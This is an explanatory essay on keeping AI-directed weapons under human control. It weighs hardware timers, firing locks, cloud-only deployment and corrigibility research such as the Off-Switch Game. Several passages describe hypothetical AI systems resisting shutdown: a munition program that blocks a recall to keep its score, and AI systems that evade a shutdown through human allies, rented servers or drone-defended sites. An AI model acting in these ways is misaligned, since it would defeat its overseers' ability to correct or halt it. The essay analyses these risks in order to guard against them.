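Some limits hold whatever the software does. A drone with a 30-minute battery and a speed of 100 km/h can't attack anything more than 50 km away on one charge. A one-way attack drone can strike only once. An independent timer, with its own battery and no data connection to the rest of the weapon, can disconnect the detonator after 20 minutes, and the software can't extend the deadline. Such a timer would physically enforce the time limit that the mission-parameters clause only recommends.

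These limits cap the harm but do not prevent it. Ten thousand one-way drones could still make 10,000 attacks in their first half hour, so the number ready to fly matters as much as how long each can stay up. If an army stores the warheads separately and soldiers mount them by hand, with only 500 drones armed at any time, only those 500 would be armed when the drones turned against people. The drawback is that the army could not launch the rest at short notice.

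Battery life limits a revolt by armed drones only while people control resupply. If the AI system directing the drones also directs robots that recharge them and load new warheads, the revolt could outlast a 30-minute battery. Limited fuel is also a poor safeguard for weapons with great endurance. An uncrewed submarine may stay at sea for months, so it would need an independent timer far more than a small electric drone does.

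The command software runs on servers with a permanent power supply, so battery life does not limit it. People could switch the servers off, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make a revolt harder. He argues that AI systems could get around a shutdown by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers, or by defending a site with drones they already operate. His argument depends on the systems having had time to prepare. He expects that if a defection became obvious while most of the computers were still in a few known buildings, people could attack or shut down those buildings and greatly reduce the number of AI systems.

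Whether people could halt the weapons therefore depends partly on where the software runs. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes an AI developer that offers its models only through the cloud. The developer claims this ensures they "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware". Whoever runs the data centre can then cut off every user at once, which is close to what halting the weapons would require. But a model in the cloud can still plan attacks and send instructions to weapons elsewhere, and weapons with their own software would keep operating after the connection ended. According to CIGI, some defence start-ups are trying to put AI directly into weapons, and China's armed forces are racing to automate nearly every aspect of warfare.

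Commanders also have to be willing to use the off switch. If an army has forgotten how to move supplies and coordinate its air defence without the software, shutting the software down in wartime could lose it the war. Regular exercises with the software off would make a shutdown a more credible option, and would cost much less than rebuilding the weapons.

### Could engineers build a weapon that accepts being switched off?

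Locks and timers are safeguards in case the software resists. Researchers have also studied how to design an AI system that would not resist. Nate Soares and colleagues called this property "corrigibility" in a 2015 paper of that name. A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. It does not deceive them, helps keep the off switch working, and passes the property on to any systems it creates.

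A simple example shows why halting such weapons is difficult. Suppose a program directing a group of munitions gets one point for each radar they destroy and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Its expected score is three if the mission continues and zero if the commander recalls the munitions. The program would therefore block the recall, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

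The munition's designers could give it five points for a recall, but then it would do better by provoking one, perhaps by threatening a hospital. They could instead give it three points either way, so that it has no reason to block or provoke a recall. Soares and colleagues examined a mathematical version of this idea, known as utility indifference, but found that it was not enough and left the problem open. A program that is indifferent to the recall also has no reason to keep its receiver in repair, or to put a working receiver into the next munition it helps to design.

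*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a more hopeful result. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. For example, it might assign a 60% chance to its action being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once then has an expected value of 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the action's true value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, which raises the expected value to 6 (0.6 × 10). The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the off switch alone.

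The advantage of waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. With an error rate of 20%, waiting is worth 4, and at 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring them. Tired operators with a second or two per target therefore pose a legal problem and also weaken the robot's reason to wait. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect supervisor.

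The result also doesn't cover the worst case, because the robot in the game shares the person's goals. A defecting system by definition pursues other goals, so uncertainty about what its operators want gives it no reason to obey them. The theory may help engineers build systems that are less likely to defect, but it can't replace a lock in a system that has already defected.

### Is the scenario a distraction?

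Sceptics have a strong argument about the weapons now in service. A mine, a ship's missile defence and a radar-seeking munition run narrow software that matches signals to a profile. The program that recognises propane tanks for a small drone can cause it to hit the wrong thing, but it can't form plans or work with other systems against people. There is no publicly documented case of a weapon deliberately turning against its operators, and Karnofsky himself calls his account of how AI systems might avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative".

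Delegates also have limited time. If they spend it on AI weapons turning against people, which may never happen, they will have less for weapons that are killing people now. Short-range drones, most of them under human control, killed hundreds of civilians in Ukraine in 2025. Governments that want to delay the negotiations could also welcome a hard new subject.

Drones that run only narrow programs could still be used against people by a more general AI system. Such a system could direct thousands of simple drones from a command post, and the drones would need no aims of their own. A software update could also connect an old drone to such a system years after its purchase. Adding a separate firing lock or an independent clock to 10,000 finished drones is much harder than including one in the design.

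Many of the useful measures would also help if AI weapons never turned against people. An independent timer ends the flight of a drone that has malfunctioned, been hacked, or been sent on a mission that a ceasefire has since made unlawful. A firing lock makes stolen drones less useful to terrorists. Negotiators could justify both measures on grounds they already accept, without having to agree on whether AI systems might ever turn against people.

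This does not hold for every measure. Buying several different designs, keeping crews able to work without their command software, and extending the rules to programs that don't fire weapons would be expensive and would do less to reduce the harm weapons cause today. The case for those measures depends much more on how likely defection is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.
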